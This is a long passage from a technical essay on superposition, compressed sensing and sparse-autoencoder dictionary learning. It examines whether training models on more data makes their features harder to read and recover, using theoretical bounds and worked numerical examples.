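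Their main example is a network that reproduces its input, where only one feature is active at a time. Training also penalizes the total activity of the neurons, a form of regularization known as an L1 penalty. Neurons then come to be shared as follows:

1. The weights start at small random values, so each feature happens to have a larger weight on one neuron than on the others.
2. Learning to reproduce the feature increases its weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. The largest weight pulls ahead and the others fall to zero.
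3. Each feature ends up on a single neuron, and some pairs of features end up on the same one by chance.
4. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's readout, and training pushes them apart.
5. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output removes the interference. The two features never occur together, so they never cancel out either. Sharing costs nothing, and training leaves them where they are.

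Adding neurons reduces this problem slowly. As a rough estimate, if n features each settle on one of m neurons at random, about n²/(2m) pairs of features will share a neuron, and half of those pairs will have opposite signs. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, there are about 25 opposite-sign pairs. Reducing the expected number to one takes 250,000 neurons, or 250 per feature.

The penalty matters because it makes individual neurons special. Lecomte says it was strong enough to align every feature with a single neuron, and that without it, looking at the angles between feature directions would make more sense.

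The assumption that features never occur together is unrealistic for language. If two features on one neuron were sometimes active at once, they would cancel out, and training would tend to separate them. Accidental sharing may therefore be less common in language models than in this example. But because it can happen, researchers can't infer a shortage of capacity just from finding polysemantic neurons.

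### Very large models and very little data

In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes making networks much larger relative to their training data than is current practice. Branwen compares language models with the human brain, which by a very loose estimate has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about 1,000 times as many as GPT-3. People learn from far less text than language models do and remember little of it word for word, but they generalize better. Branwen suggests that language models memorize so much because they are too small for their data and converge on the first solution that works.

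The proposal is to train a model with 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million carefully chosen words. At the upper end, that is one word per million parameters, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall to push the model out of memorized solutions until it found a general one. The essay compares this to grokking, in which a small network memorizes arithmetic examples and much later begins to solve new ones.

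Branwen expects such a model to contain compact algorithms that researchers could extract and check after removing the surplus parameters. Branwen considers mixture-of-experts designs "somewhat risky" for this purpose because they reduce the network's effective size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* is explicitly speculative. Branwen rates the idea "unlikely" and notes there is essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters.

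Experiments by Henighan and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues give a reason to doubt Branwen's proposal, since their networks memorized individual examples when trained on small datasets. Neither group used the proposed learning rates or networks near the proposed size. Bereska and colleagues provide some evidence for the proposal, since their arithmetic network had fewer effective features once it stopped memorizing, but that change came from longer training, not from greater size.

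### What a network does with spare capacity

Extra capacity reduces interference if the network uses it to keep features apart. Kong and colleagues forced networks to do this by giving the pieces of a neuron separate inputs, and Gao and colleagues did so by limiting the number of connections. Mixture-of-experts models partly separate features through routing. An ordinary dense network may use the extra room to represent more features, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, so superposition stays as dense as before.

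These experiments support the assumption that a shortage of room can cause interference, but they don't show that more training data causes the shortage. Kong and colleagues reduced interference without changing the amount of data or the number of nonzero parameters, so the ratio between the two can't explain the reduction.

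## Reading features whose directions are known

Suppose that more training data does make superposition denser. This makes a model harder to interpret only if densely packed features are harder to read. The simplest way to study that is to assume that the researcher already knows the feature directions. The researcher then has an activation h and a matrix W, whose d columns are the directions, and needs to find the strengths f in

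h = Wf.

These are m equations in d unknowns. When d is larger than m, infinitely many lists of strengths fit the same activation. Sparsity narrows the choice to lists with at most k nonzero strengths. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs signals from few measurements, provides the theory of when this is enough to identify the strengths.

Nobody has such a matrix for a language model, so the theory describes a best case. If features can't be read even when their directions are known, dictionary learning can't recover them either.

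### Coherence and the Welch bound

The simplest readout measures how far the activation points along each direction. If every direction has length 1, the interference in the reading for feature i is the sum of fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over the other active features. The coherence μ is the largest absolute overlap between any two different directions. If no strength exceeds 1, the interference is at most kμ.

For features that are either on (1) or off (0), an active feature reads at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and an inactive one at most kμ. A threshold can always tell them apart if

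k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The Welch bound limits how small the coherence can be:

μ ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

A layer with 4,096 dimensions might hold 1 million features, or 244 per dimension, with 50 active at once. The coherence is at least 0.0156, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features, fewer than the 50 here. The limit is still 32 with 10 million features, because the Welch bound on coherence barely changes at such densities. If the directions are random, the largest of the 1 million features' 500 billion pairwise overlaps would be about 0.11, so the guarantee would cover only about five active features.

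This guarantee is very conservative. It assumes that every active feature overlaps with the one being read as much as the worst pair does, and that all the interference has the same sign. Features may therefore still be readable when the condition isn't met.

### Basis pursuit and restricted isometry

A better method looks for a small set of features that together explain the activation. Trying every set is infeasible, since there are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million. Basis pursuit instead finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size, |f₁| + … + |f_d|, that satisfy Wf = h, which standard optimization algorithms can do.

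For example, take three features in two dimensions, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 3 is active, with strength 1, then h = (0.6, 0.8). The simple readout gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1, as if all three features were active. Basis pursuit finds the combination of features that reproduces h with the smallest total strength. Feature 3 alone has a total strength of 1, while features 1 and 2 together need 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so basis pursuit correctly returns feature 3.

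It fails if features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, because two dimensions are too few to identify two active features among three. The activation is then (1, 1), but 0.25 of feature 1 plus 1.25 of feature 3 produces the same activation with a total strength of 1.5 instead of 2.

The restricted isometry property is a condition that rules out such failures. A matrix W has it at order s if, for every f with at most s nonzero strengths,

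(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is the length of f and δ is a constant below 1. In other words, storing a sparse list of strengths roughly preserves its length. Two lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k places. If the property holds at order 2k, their difference can't shrink to zero, so they can't produce the same activation. Basis pursuit needs δ to be small enough as well.

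In 2006, Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, showed that random directions make exact recovery possible once the width m is on the order of k log(d/k). For the layer above, k ln(d/k) is about 495. The formula leaves out a constant, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured at about 2 on simulated data. That would put the required width near 990, well below 4,096. The paper's main simulations had at most 10,000 features, so applying the constant to a million features is an extrapolation.

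However, a trained network's directions aren't random. Whether two sparse lists can produce the same activations depends on the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues also note that this number is usually intractable to compute. Even someone who knew every direction in a language model might be unable to check whether the guarantee applied.

### One fixed linear readout

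A linear readout uses the same weights for every activation, whereas optimization has to be run again for each one. The readout takes less compute and is closer to what the next layer can do in one step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how much width a linear readout requires if it must work for every combination of k active features.

They prove that a width on the order of k² log d is enough. With random directions that wide, every overlap is below ε/k, so k active features cause a total error of less than ε. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better, even if the readout for a feature points in a different direction from the feature itself. For yes-or-no features, the argument runs as follows:

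1. Scale each readout so that its own feature, when active alone, reads 1.
2. List the response of every readout to every feature in a d × d table. The diagonal entries are all 1, and the table's rank is at most m because everything passes through m dimensions.
3. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table with such a low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. This is also true of any large enough subset of the features, so there must be many large entries.
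4. If m is too small, some readout therefore responds to 2k other features with a size above 1/k. At least k of these responses have the same sign.
5. Activating those k features together shifts the reading by more than 1, which is enough to confuse the presence of the feature with its absence.

The resulting lower bound is on the order of k² log(d/k)/log k. It requires k to be below √d, here 1,000. It still applies if the readout adds a constant and a ReLU, as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does. Garg and colleagues also give a version for features with graded strengths, but with a million features and 50 active, it only covers permitted errors above 0.79, so it is of little use here.

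The table gives the values of these formulas without their constants.

| Features d | Active k | Optimization: k ln(d/k) | Linear readout, lower bound: k² ln(d/k)/ln k | Linear readout, sufficient: k² ln d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 495 | 6,300 | 34,500 |
| 10 million | 50 | 610 | 7,800 | 40,300 |
| 1 million | 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

The constants can be large. For a permitted error of one half, the explicit construction by Garg and colleagues would need about 550,000 dimensions in the first case. But the formulas show how the required width grows. Multiplying the number of features by ten raises the width needed for optimization by 23% and the width sufficient for a linear readout by 17%. Doubling the number of active features raises these widths by 86% and 300%, respectively.

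The difficulty of reading features therefore depends much more on how many are active at once than on density. With the measured constant of 2, optimization in 4,096 dimensions could recover about 246 active features out of 1 million, or 188 out of 10 million, so a tenfold increase in density reduces the number that can be active at once by about a quarter.

Garg and colleagues also show that large overlaps between feature directions don't always prevent linear readout. They add the same long vector to every feature direction, which makes all the directions nearly parallel. The features remain readable because the readouts can be almost perpendicular to the shared vector. A researcher therefore can't conclude that two features are hard to separate just because their directions are similar.

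### Typical inputs are easier

The k² requirement covers the worst combination of features, which may never occur. Shi and colleagues point out that average accuracy can behave differently, and a rough calculation suggests the difference is large.

If the directions are random, the interference on a reading has a standard deviation of about √(k/m), which is 0.11 with k = 50 active features and m = 4,096 dimensions. If every active feature has strength 1 and a feature counts as present when it reads above 0.6, then one of the million inactive features would be wrongly counted as present on about 3 inputs in 100, and an active feature would be missed on about one input in 150. This simple readout would therefore be almost perfect on typical inputs, even though the layer is too narrow for the coherence guarantee.

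The number of false alarms rises to about 0.3 per input with 10 million features, or to about 43,000 with 500 active features out of 1 million. A weak feature, such as one of strength 0.3, would almost never cross the threshold.

The threshold is essential. Shi and colleagues' bound for linear readouts without a threshold implies that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, the average share of variance explained is at most m/d. This is 0.4% for 1 million features and 0.04% for 10 million, so the bound falls tenfold when density rises tenfold. Features that score 0.4% on this measure can still be almost perfectly readable with a threshold, because each is present on only one input in 20,000. A linear readout also picks up interference on the other 19,999 inputs, which swamps the signal, and a threshold removes nearly all of that interference. Denser superposition could therefore look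 like a loss of information to researchers who rely on linear readouts.

### When rare features raise the number active

The average number of active features per input is the sum of all the features' frequencies. A million new features that each occur on one input in a million add one active feature on average. If each occurs on one input in 20,000, they add 50.

In the earlier example with a = 1.2, 100 times as much data raised the number of learnable features from 290,000 to 13 million but hardly changed the number of active features. If 50 were active at the start, about 52 would be active at the end. The width needed for optimization, again leaving out its constant, would rise from about 430 to 650. With a = 1.08, the number of active features would rise from 50 to about 57.

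The result changes if frequencies fall more slowly. With an exponent of 0.8 over the same range of features, the number of active features rises from 50 to 111. An exponent below 1 can't hold for an unlimited number of features, because the total frequency would be infinite, but it could hold over a limited range. Extra data would then make features harder to read mainly by making more of them active at once.

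The average k can also hide difficult inputs. Rare features may occur together, as when a passage in an uncommon language activates many features specific to that language. Such a passage could have a much higher k than ordinary text, even if the average barely changes.

### Noise folding

The guarantees so far assume that inactive features have a strength of exactly zero. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, studied what happens when every strength contains some noise before it is stored. The activation becomes

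h = W(f + z) + w,

where z is noise in the feature strengths and w is noise in the activation. If each entry of z has variance σ₀² and each entry of w has variance σ², then for evenly spread directions the total noise in each coordinate of h has variance

σ² + (d/m)σ₀².

The factor d/m appears because the layer adds up the noise from all d features, including the inactive ones. Arias-Castro and Eldar show that the same formula is a good approximation for many kinds of random directions. The coherence and restricted isometry constants hardly change, so the usual recovery methods still apply, but the noise is greater.

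Noise folding is the clearest way density itself could limit recovery. At 244 features per dimension, it amplifies the variance of noise in the feature strengths 244-fold, and the standard deviation about 16-fold. The noise in each strength must therefore have a standard deviation below 0.0064 to keep its contribution to a reading below 0.1. With 10 million features, the limit is 0.002. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) cites a stronger result, that identifying the active components exactly despite such noise requires the number of measurements to grow in proportion to the size of the signal. In a neural network, the width would have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

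How far this applies to language models depends on where their noise comes from. The factor d/m assumes that each extra feature adds its own, equally large noise on every input. This could happen if a network computes features imperfectly and leaves small nonzero values on those that should be zero. The AND networks of Hänni and colleagues have small errors of this kind unless a correction step removes them. Noise that enters after storage is not amplified, and a ReLU that sets inactive features to exactly zero before storage would prevent the problem.

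Rare features can act as noise. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* explains that a signal's many weak components, which a decoder can't recover individually, have a similar effect to folded noise. The total activity of the rare features determines how much they interfere. In the example with a = 1.2, the 13 million extra features add only about two active features, which would contribute interference with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Extra features therefore do little harm as long as their activations are zero when they are absent, but could do a lot otherwise.

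### Different features, same activation

Even without noise, some combinations of features are impossible to distinguish. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU recovers it exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so if all three features are active with equal strength, the activation is the same as if none were, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

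These three directions have the lowest coherence possible for three features in two dimensions, so spreading directions evenly doesn't prevent collisions. Adding dimensions prevents them if the directions then have the restricted isometry property at a high enough order.

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that training may not produce low coherence. These networks often represented two features as opposite directions, which gives a coherence of 1, the worst possible value, so none of the guarantees hold for them. Training can save space by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together in the training data. Researchers could then read features correctly on ordinary inputs but misread them on an unusual one, which matters if they hope to detect unusual behaviour.

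### The limits of a single-pass encoder

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes all the latents in a single pass instead of solving an optimization problem for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as a fast approximation to full sparse inference. Researchers call it amortized inference, because the computation for training one encoder is spread over all the activations it later encodes. The loss of accuracy compared with full optimization is called the amortization gap.

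*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero when at least two features can be active and there are more features than dimensions, even if the directions satisfy the conditions for exact recovery. The encoder's matrix can only map activations onto an m-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space of latents. The nonlinearity then acts on each latent separately, which isn't enough to move every point to its correct position. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is, or that it grows with density.

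O'Neill and colleagues ran a small test with 16 features in 8 dimensions. The features' directions were known, and three features were active at a time. They scored each method by how well its recovered strengths correlated with the true ones. An encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder's encoder. Optimizing the strengths for each input, starting from the autoencoder's answer, scored highest. The extra layer had a larger advantage in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the encoders learned from the true strengths. But 20 features were active in that test, so the larger advantage could come from having more active features instead of more features per dimension.

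An intermediate option is matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time:

1. Find the direction that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
3. Find the direction that best matches what remains, and repeat.

In the earlier example with h = (0.6, 0.8), matching pursuit selects feature 3 first. This leaves no remainder, so it doesn't add features 1 and 2. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that single-pass recovery has a theoretical guarantee only when coherence is low. Matching pursuit can succeed with high coherence if the strongly overlapping directions form small groups.

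Costa and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder with matching pursuit as its encoder and tested it on images of handwritten digits. It reconstructed the images better than four single-pass designs at every number of active latents tested, with half as many parameters. With ten latents active, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The entries in its dictionary overlapped more than those in most of the others, but the latents it selected for any one image overlapped less. The true features of these images are unknown, so the test does not show whether it recovered them better.

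The single-pass encoder may also cause some known defects of sparse autoencoders. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) studied several, including latents that never activate and features that split across several latents. Making the latents sparser usually worsened more than one of these defects, while relying less on the shared encoder significantly reduced them. A researcher who sees more such defects in a heavily trained model should check whether a better encoder removes them before blaming superposition.

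O'Neill and colleagues mention the concern that more powerful encoders could extract features that the language model itself doesn't use. The model's next layer starts with a linear step, so it may have little use for a feature that only lengthy optimization can recover. If so, the features that matter most to the model's behaviour should be among the easier ones to read. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can combine information over several layers.

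O'Neill and colleagues tested whether stronger encoders produce less meaningful latents, using activations from GPT-2. They asked a language model to describe each latent and then to predict from the description where it would be active. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and an optimization method that they had not tuned well. Each method learned its own directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

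Barin-Pacela and colleagues isolated it using simulated data. With the true directions, optimization performed almost perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. It recovered the features' strengths well enough to predict a property of the input with about 97% accuracy, even for combinations of features absent from the training data. They kept the number of features per dimension fixed as the number of features grew, so this result doesn't show what happens when more features share each dimension. When they kept the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder and replaced only its encoder with the same optimization, recovery hardly improved, which means the learned directions were the main source of error.

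## Learning feature directions that are unknown

Learning feature directions is harder than reading features whose directions are known. In compressed sensing, engineers know the matrix W because they built the measuring device. Someone studying a language model has to work out both W and the strengths f from the activations h = Wf.

Activations can't determine a dictionary completely, because you can renumber its features, double a direction and halve its strengths, or reverse a direction and the sign of its strengths. The new dictionary explains the activations equally well, and each feature is still active on the same inputs. A dictionary is therefore called identifiable if every other dictionary that explains the data under the same assumptions differs from it only in the order, sign and scale of its features. Requiring strengths to be non-negative removes the ambiguity in sign.

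No dictionary is identifiable without an assumption of sparsity. An autoencoder with two latents for each coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative, copies every activation perfectly, but its latents give no information about the features. Limiting how many latents can be active at once rules out this autoencoder, because it would need thousands.

### Classical guarantees

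In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright studied dictionaries with no more features than dimensions, whose features are active at random. Their method searches for a weighted sum of the coordinates that is zero on as many samples as possible. A sum that isolates one feature is zero whenever that feature is absent, so it is zero more often than a sum that mixes two features. The method fails in superposition because no weighted sum isolates a feature completely.

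In 2014, Arora, Ge and Moitra extended such guarantees to cases with more features than dimensions, provided the feature directions overlap little. Two activations that share a feature tend to point in more similar directions than two that don't. Their algorithm uses this to find groups of activations with one feature in common, then estimates that feature's direction from the group. In m dimensions, it allows at most about √m/log m active features per activation, which is only about 8 for 4,096 dimensions.

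In 2015, Hillar and Sommer studied the conditions under which data determine the dictionary, regardless of the learning algorithm. If no two combinations of k active features produce the same activation, enough samples are consistent with only one dictionary, so any method that reproduces those samples with k features each has found it. However, their general guarantees require samples from every possible set of k features.

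Also in 2015, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach showed that, even with noise and outliers, the usual objective (squared error plus a penalty on total strength) has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. Training from a random start may not reach that minimum.

The table gives the sample counts without their constants, for a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

| Result | Samples sufficient | Example |
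|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | m log m | 34,000 for 4,096 features |
| Spielman and colleagues, efficient algorithm | m² log² m | 1.2 billion for 4,096 features |
| Arora and colleagues | about (d²/k²) log d when k is small | 220 billion for 1 million features, 8 active |
| Hillar and Sommer | several for every set of k features | over 10²³⁵ for 1 million features, 50 active |
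| Gribonval and colleagues | m·d³ | 4 × 10²¹ for 1 million features |

These sample numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and practical methods often work with far fewer. But they show how little the classical theory guarantees for a language model.

### Why a low error is not enough

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations exactly and still assign the wrong strengths to features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The first lies along one dimension, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first. The reconstruction error is zero because 1.0 − 0.8 and 0.2 − 0 both equal 0.2.

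The paper proves that a simple autoencoder recovers the features exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where inputs almost never have more than one active feature. This is a stricter condition than each feature being rare. If 50 of a million features are active on average, each is absent from 99.995% of inputs, yet the 50 still interfere with each other. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't apply above two features per dimension.

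*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analysed a broader family of methods, including crosscoders. Its approximation, too, is accurate only when inputs rarely contain more than one active feature. Even in this easy case, an autoencoder with more latents than there are features has many perfect solutions. In an example with four features, the learned directions reproduced the data almost perfectly but matched none of the true directions.

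Training can also stall at a poor solution. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and outputs their average. The second never activates, so it receives no training signal. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error. Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist for every grouping of features that the latents could detect, as long as at least one group contains several features. This helps explain why restarting inactive latents improves training. The theorem does not show how often training gets stuck, because in practice the encoder and decoder change together.

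The sparsity penalty also introduces distortions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that every feature must meet in a dictionary that minimizes squared error plus total strength. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are both active with strength 1. Representing them separately takes a total strength of 2, but representing them with a single latent pointing halfway between them takes √2, or about 1.41. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the penalty by giving common combinations of features their own latents. With unlimited latents, there is an optimal solution in which every data point has its own latent.

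Hierarchical features cause a similar problem. If a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, an optimal dictionary can't contain both unless their directions are identical. It may instead have one latent for each breed, which researchers call feature splitting, or a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors, which they call feature absorption.

Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 and found that none broke this kind of condition on the autoencoder's training dataset, though some did on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. The penalty would therefore leave out the missing hierarchies whether or not GPT-2 represents "dog" and "labrador" separately. A researcher who sees features split in a heavily trained model can't attribute the splitting to superposition without ruling out the penalty as the cause.

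### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Recovery is provable under stronger assumptions. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) count a feature as identifiable even if another dictionary splits it into pieces, as long as the pieces combine to give nearly the original direction. They prove that features are identifiable in this sense if few are active at once, their directions overlap little, they are reasonably strong when present, and they rarely occur together. The last condition is demanding because, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be well below 1/√d.

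With a million features, any feature present on more than 0.1% of inputs exceeds that limit, even if all features are independent. The limit also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the share of inputs on which a feature was present approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

Chen and colleagues also designed a training method with a recovery guarantee. It adjusts the constant in each latent until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs, rather than penalizing activity. If all d features are about equally common, this target share must be above a feature's frequency, roughly 1/d, and below an upper limit. Density affects the upper limit only when d exceeds about m², where m is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 17 million features. Beyond that point the limit is about m/d, so it falls as superposition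 gets denser. But the permitted range still spans a factor of about m, and a researcher can choose a lower target.

Unequal feature frequencies are a bigger obstacle, because the proof requires every feature to be as common as the most common one, up to a logarithmic factor. In the earlier example with a = 1.2 and 13 million features, the most common feature is about 360 million times as frequent as the rarest.

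Chen and colleagues simulated a milder imbalance with 384 features in 100 dimensions, where half the features were rarer than the rest. With a single target, recovery fell markedly once the rare features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the others. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target, still recovered a good portion of the rare features when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often. In theory, the number of latents the method needs can also grow exponentially with the number of active features, but three latents per feature were enough in the simulations because latents avoided features that others had already learned.

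### What happens to the features that don't fit

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) addresses unequal frequencies and dictionaries that are too small. It first proves a uniqueness theorem that doesn't require knowing the number of features. The theorem assumes that at most k features are active at a time, that sparse combinations remain distinguishable, and that every set of k features occurs with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, the dictionary of true features is the only one of its size that can reproduce the activations exactly with k latents at a time. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2k latents on some inputs, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than k.

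Their second theorem covers a dictionary with only L latents that approximately reproduces activations. Such a dictionary recovers a feature if that feature's frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features beyond the L most common. The features that don't fit in the dictionary can therefore prevent it from recovering some of the L most common ones.

More training data can therefore make even common features harder to recover. Suppose the dictionary has 100,000 latents and the model is the billion-parameter one from the earlier example, with a = 1.2. Increasing the training data from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter then more than triples both the combined frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary and the frequency a feature needs for guaranteed recovery. This happens because of the dictionary's size rather than crowding in the model, so a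 larger dictionary would help.

The guarantee is very weak, though. For a = 1.2, the number of features it covers grows as L^(1/6), so with a million latents it covers about ten, up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations and don't think the bound is tight.

Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about hierarchies than Dorrell does. They prove that a large enough dictionary finds latents that activate on the same inputs as "dog" and as each breed, although the exact directions remain ambiguous. The results differ because the objectives differ. Dorrell's objective penalizes total strength, so using two latents for a labrador always increases the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents, so a second latent adds no penalty if the total stays within the limit.

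They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In one of the models, a latent for words beginning with "a" faded in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest. The fading disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per input as the largest, so too low a limit on that number seems to have caused the splitting.

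About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger dictionary. This is encouraging, but dictionaries trained with the same objective could share the same distortion.

### Assumptions that real activations break

Many of these guarantees assume that features occur independently, or at least that no feature implies another. In language, many features do imply others. In their largest dictionary for one of the models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one was a special case of the other, such as "jazz" and "John Coltrane".

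Another assumption is that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A dictionary of single directions needs several latents to cover such a circle, and the number may depend on the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues argue that one-dimensional features can produce these shapes if their activity is correlated, so the circles may not refute the assumption.

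The theorems also tend to assume that the researcher knows k, the number of active features. In a real model, nobody knows this number, and it probably varies between inputs. Peng and colleagues raised their cap from 32 to 128 latents as their dictionaries grew, and their experiment with words beginning with "a" shows that the wrong cap can change which features appear.

Even the equation h = Wf may not hold. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied networks that predict labels from underlying variables. Their result depends on the effective dimension, which is the number of independent combinations of those variables that affect the label probabilities. If a layer is at least this wide, then in the best solution the part of its activation that affects the prediction is a linear function of the variables. The best solution for a narrower layer is generally nonlinear. In a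 test with an effective dimension of eight, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones at widths below eight, but not at widths of eight or more.

Superposition is still possible because there can be more variables than effective dimensions. Sparse recovery can still find the individual variables if few are active at a time and their sparse combinations remain distinguishable.

A language model also predicts a label, the next token, from a vocabulary much larger than the model's width. The effective dimension of text could therefore exceed the width, and more varied training data could raise that dimension further. Dictionary learning would then work poorly because the features would no longer be linear, which is a different problem from having too many features per dimension.

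### Choosing the inputs

Researchers who have a model can do more than record its activations on ordinary text. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, shows how much they could gain by choosing the inputs. The setting is a function that adds up the responses to n directions,

g(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x),

where each response σᵢ can have almost any shape that isn't too steep. The researcher chooses x and observes g(x) with a small error. Liu proves that an algorithm can find every direction with a nonlinear response, up to sign. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, the number of features and the required accuracy. The features need not be sparse, and their directions can overlap heavily, as long as no two lie on almost the same line.

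The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves:

1. The response to a single direction contains only waves that run along that direction. In the transform, these waves lie on one line through the origin.
2. The transform of the whole function is therefore concentrated on n such lines, even if n is larger than the number of dimensions.
3. By choosing queries carefully, the algorithm estimates how much of the transform lies in a given region. It discards nearly empty regions and divides the others until it has located the lines.

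Linear responses leave no such trace, because two of them add up to a single linear response: a₁(v₁·x) + a₂(v₂·x) = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂)·x. The result therefore relies on the network's nonlinearity, whereas dictionary learning relies on sparsity.

Learning feature directions is much harder for a researcher who can't choose the inputs. For random inputs, lower bounds rule out an efficient general method within a broad class of algorithms. Ordinary dictionary learning has even less information, because it uses the activations without observing how a later part of the network responds to them. It also depends on which features occur together in the text. If two features always occur together, no number of samples can separate them, but a researcher who sets the activations directly could vary one without the other.

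It is less clear what the method would find in a language model. Each output of an MLP layer has the form of g, but the directions are its neurons' input weights, which anyone with the model can read directly. Most of those neurons are also polysemantic. To find more meaningful features, researchers would need a larger part of the model that also has approximately the form of g, and Liu doesn't show that one exists.

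### How many activations a rare feature needs

Dictionary learning can't find a feature that is missing from its sample. If a feature appears once in a billion tokens, a researcher needs about 100 billion activations to see it 100 times. Storing them would take about 800 terabytes, at 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. Researchers can avoid storing activations by training the autoencoder while the model runs, but they still have to process all the text. With batches of 4,096 activations, the feature would appear about once every 244,000 training steps.

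The same billion-parameter model with a = 1.2 shows what this means for heavily trained models. Suppose dictionary learning has enough latents and needs 100 occurrences of a feature to learn it, while the model itself needs 1,000. Both thresholds are only illustrative. The last three columns show the share of the model's features that occur often enough in the sample for dictionary learning.

| Tokens per parameter | Features the model has learned | 1 billion activations | 10 billion activations | 100 billion activations |
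|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290,000 | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 2 million | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 13 million | 1% | 8% | 56% |

With 10 billion activations, the share falls from 100% to 8% as the model's training data increase a hundredfold. Denser packing of features does not cause this fall, because the calculation does not include interference. A researcher could easily mistake the same pattern in real models for an effect of superposition.

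The number of features within reach, however, rises from 290,000 to about 1.1 million, because the model trained on less data hasn't learned all the features that 10 billion activations could reveal. The heavily trained model is therefore harder to interpret if the goal is to miss as few features as possible, but not if the goal is to find as many as possible. Someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour would care about the features they miss.

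Sampling also becomes a problem sooner than geometry. In the earlier example with 50 active features, going from 1 million to 10 million features raised the width needed for sparse optimization by 23%. With a = 1.2, the rarest of 10 million features is about 16 times rarer than the rarest of 1 million, so a researcher needs about 16 times as many activations to see it the same number of times.

Researchers can find a rare feature with less text if they choose text about its subject. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens of general web text may appear once in a few thousand tokens of a specialist manual. But this works only for subjects that researchers think to look for, and a dictionary fitted to specialist text may not work well on ordinary text.

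A dictionary may not learn a latent for a feature even if the feature appears often enough in the data to be learned. Training minimizes the average error, and a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to that average. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, training can usually reduce the error more by using the latents for common features or combinations of them.

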